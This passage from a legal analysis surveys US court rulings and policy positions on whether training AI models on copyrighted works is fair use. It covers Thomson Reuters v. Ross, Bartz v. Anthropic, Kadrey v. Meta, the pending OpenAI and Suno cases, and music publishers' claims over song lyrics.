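Congress could require payment without letting owners refuse permission, as it did for cover versions in 1909. Once a song's owner has allowed a first recording to go on sale, anyone else may record the song for a fee set under the law. A similar licence for AI training would give Schwartz the payment he wants and let developers use every song, but it would not give the Elvis owners the control they want from an injunction.

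### The leading US rulings

The table lists the leading US decisions since 2025 on whether fair use covers AI training.

| Decision | Court | What the company copied | Generative model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, February 2025 | Federal trial court, Delaware | Legal summaries, to train a search tool | No | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Federal trial court, Northern California | Books, to train Claude and stock a library | Yes | Training was fair use, keeping pirated library copies was not |
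| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Federal trial court, Northern California | Books, to train Llama | Yes | Fair use, on the evidence the authors offered |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, September 2026 | Federal appeals court, Third Circuit | The same legal summaries | No | Not fair use, trial court upheld |

The first of these decisions, against Ross, was also the first US ruling on fair use in an AI copyright case, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). AI companies then won twice on training that summer before the ruling against Ross was upheld, so the decisions do not show a steady decline in the defence's success.

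Both judges in the generative-AI cases considered training highly transformative. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Chhabria thought this meant the authors had to win decisively on market harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both 2025 decisions depended on the facts of each case.

### Why Ross lost

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, adds short summaries called headnotes to judges' opinions. Each states a point of law and links to the passage it comes from. Ross wanted to build a rival service that would take questions in ordinary English and return relevant passages from court opinions.

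To train its software, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based their questions on thousands of headnotes. For example, they could take a headnote saying that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days and ask whether that is true. The passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote was usually the "great" answer. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which kinds of question.

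The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, he decided the first and fourth fair-use factors, purpose and market effect, for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross. Ross's fair-use defence lost ground on market effect, which Bibas had earlier left to a jury. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that he became convinced Ross threatened both Westlaw's business and its chance to license its data.

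The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It had advertised its service against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched.

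### How much *Ross* helps the song owners

The Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so its decision does not bind Judge Lee in California. The court also pointed out that Ross's software was not generative. It only returned existing passages from court opinions. Even so, copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

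The outcome is awkward for Anthropic because Ross lost even though its users never saw the copied headnotes. The software gave them only public-domain court opinions, which Bibas counted in Ross's favour under the third factor. A developer can therefore infringe by training on protected text even if it keeps that text out of its answers. Anthropic relies on its guardrails to defend training, but *Ross* suggests that even perfect guardrails might not be enough if the finished product replaces the original.

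The second factor will probably count against Anthropic, though it favoured Ross, which had copied short statements of law that often follow the judge's wording.

Thomson Reuters could point to law firms that had switched to Ross, but the music publishers have not produced similar evidence of customers leaving a lyrics service for Claude.

Groups on each side disagree about how much *Ross* matters. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Its *Mid-Year Review* (2025) had acknowledged that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* found some generative training fair, but predicted that the rulings would have limited impact on other cases. It is selective to play down two rulings about generative models and then apply a ruling about a search tool to those models. But *Ross* has the advantage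 that an appeals court has reviewed it, unlike the other two.

Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours broader fair use, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had harmed fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The doctrine could matter for a one-sentence rule of law, but it offers Anthropic almost no help with lyrics, since songwriters have many ways to describe heartbreak.

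### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department disagree

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, released a report on generative AI training. It concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. The Office thought training a model on a large and varied collection of works would often be transformative. It saw a weaker case for fair use when a developer trains a model to produce works like those it was trained on, for the same audience, such as a music generator trained on recordings.

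In its report, the Office also treated the source of the text and the developer's safeguards as relevant. Knowingly using pirated copies weighs against fair use but isn't decisive, while effective guardrails weigh in favour. On these criteria, Anthropic has a better defence for lyrics it collected from licensed websites than for torrented songbooks. The Office supported the market dilution theory too. It preferred to let voluntary licensing develop before asking Congress to intervene.

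The Justice Department took a position much closer to the AI companies' in a statement filed on 1 September 2026 in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, which include the New York Times' suit. According to Sag, the department called training highly transformative and rejected market dilution as a relevant harm. It argued that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such, and that Chhabria had discussed dilution without full argument from the parties. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reported the department's warning that compulsory "paid licensing" would put US AI companies at a competitive disadvantage.

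That warning is mainly a reason for Congress to act. It has little bearing on whether copying a particular article or song meets the four-factor test, although courts can consider the public benefits of a use. The department also argued, as Anthropic does in the first Concord case, that judges should separate training from any infringing output.

Neither document binds a judge. The department spoke for the United States, but Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that its filing surprised key agencies. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the filing, and Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court still ruled against Ross later that month.

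### What scholars who support fair use argue

Sag's defence of training depends on what he calls non-expressive use. A plagiarism checker, for instance, copies a student's essay to compare its wording with other essays, but nobody reads the stored copy for its ideas or style. Courts have often allowed this kind of copying, including by search engines, because the company does not ordinarily pass the original expression on to the public.

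Training resembles a plagiarism checker's copying when a model learns general patterns from a lyric and never repeats it. The comparison becomes less convincing as the model memorises and reproduces more. A plagiarism checker that showed complete essays to anyone who asked would also be hard to defend. Sag's theory therefore supports Anthropic's training better than it supports the answers the publishers collected from Claude in 2023.

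The distinction between learning and reproducing can be correct even if it is convenient, as Schwartz says. Copyright has long protected a writer's expression and left ideas, facts and general style free for others to use. A songwriter can study Presley's hits and write a new song about loneliness without paying anyone. Schwartz's criticism is stronger if developers rely on the distinction while doing little to stop their models from reproducing protected text.

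The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI litigation. It argued that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A judge could apply similar reasoning to a chatbot that looks up "All Shook Up" and copies the lyrics from a website.

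### The OpenAI, Suno and image-generator cases

Judge Sidney Stein in New York may decide the next major dispute. In September 2026, both sides in the lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported on 11 November that Stein had not yet ruled and had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

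The Recording Industry Association of America and the National Music Publishers' Association supported the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the image-generator company Midjourney supported OpenAI. CCIA, a trade association, argues that training is fair use, and its *AI and Copyrights* (2026) called the litigation the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the issue. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which filed a brief on the other side, describes the companies' conduct as stealing.

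Rijo reports that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If each work qualified for a separate award, damages at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. That potential liability puts heavy pressure on OpenAI to win or settle, but it doesn't help Stein decide whether the company's copying was fair.

Stein might also treat licensing differently from the California judges. He has to follow the New York appeals court's decision in *Texaco*, which counted lost fees from an established licensing market against fair use. News publishers now sell AI licences, and the Times has licensed its articles to Amazon. But news reports contain many facts that anyone may use, so the second factor should be less of a problem for OpenAI than it is for Anthropic with lyrics.

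The record labels' suits against Suno could produce a more direct ruling on music. A song generator's output competes with recordings for listeners, much as Ross competed with Westlaw for lawyers. By 30 October, the court had not ruled on fair use in the labels' first case. Suno asked the court to pause the second case, which covers more than 60,000 recordings, until that ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A loss for Suno would hurt Anthropic less than a loss for OpenAI would, since Claude does much more than write songs.

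Image generators raise the same issue for visual artists. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) predicted motions during 2026 that could decide artists' claims against Stability AI and separate cases against Google and Nvidia.

### Lawsuits, settlements and licences

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that owners filed eight new AI copyright suits that month. The number shows that many owners think their claims are worth pursuing, but not that courts are becoming more receptive to them. Copyright's three-year deadline may explain some of the filings, since owners who learned of a company's copying in 2023 risk losing claims if they wait. The size of Anthropic's settlement with authors may have encouraged others.

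The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement as the largest known copyright payout in US history. But Anthropic paid it over the pirated library, after the court had ruled in its favour on training.

Judge Lee did not rule on fair use in her October remark, reported by Law360, that Anthropic's arguments were "slippery", or in her 4 November dismissal in the second Concord case.

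Licensing deals can affect the fair-use defence more than lawsuits or complaints can. If more judges follow *Texaco* and count lost licence fees as harm to the owner, developers who pay some owners could make it harder to claim fair use against the rest. Buying a licence does not concede that the law requires one. The Supreme Court refused to treat 2 Live Crew's request for permission to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman" as an admission that the group needed it.
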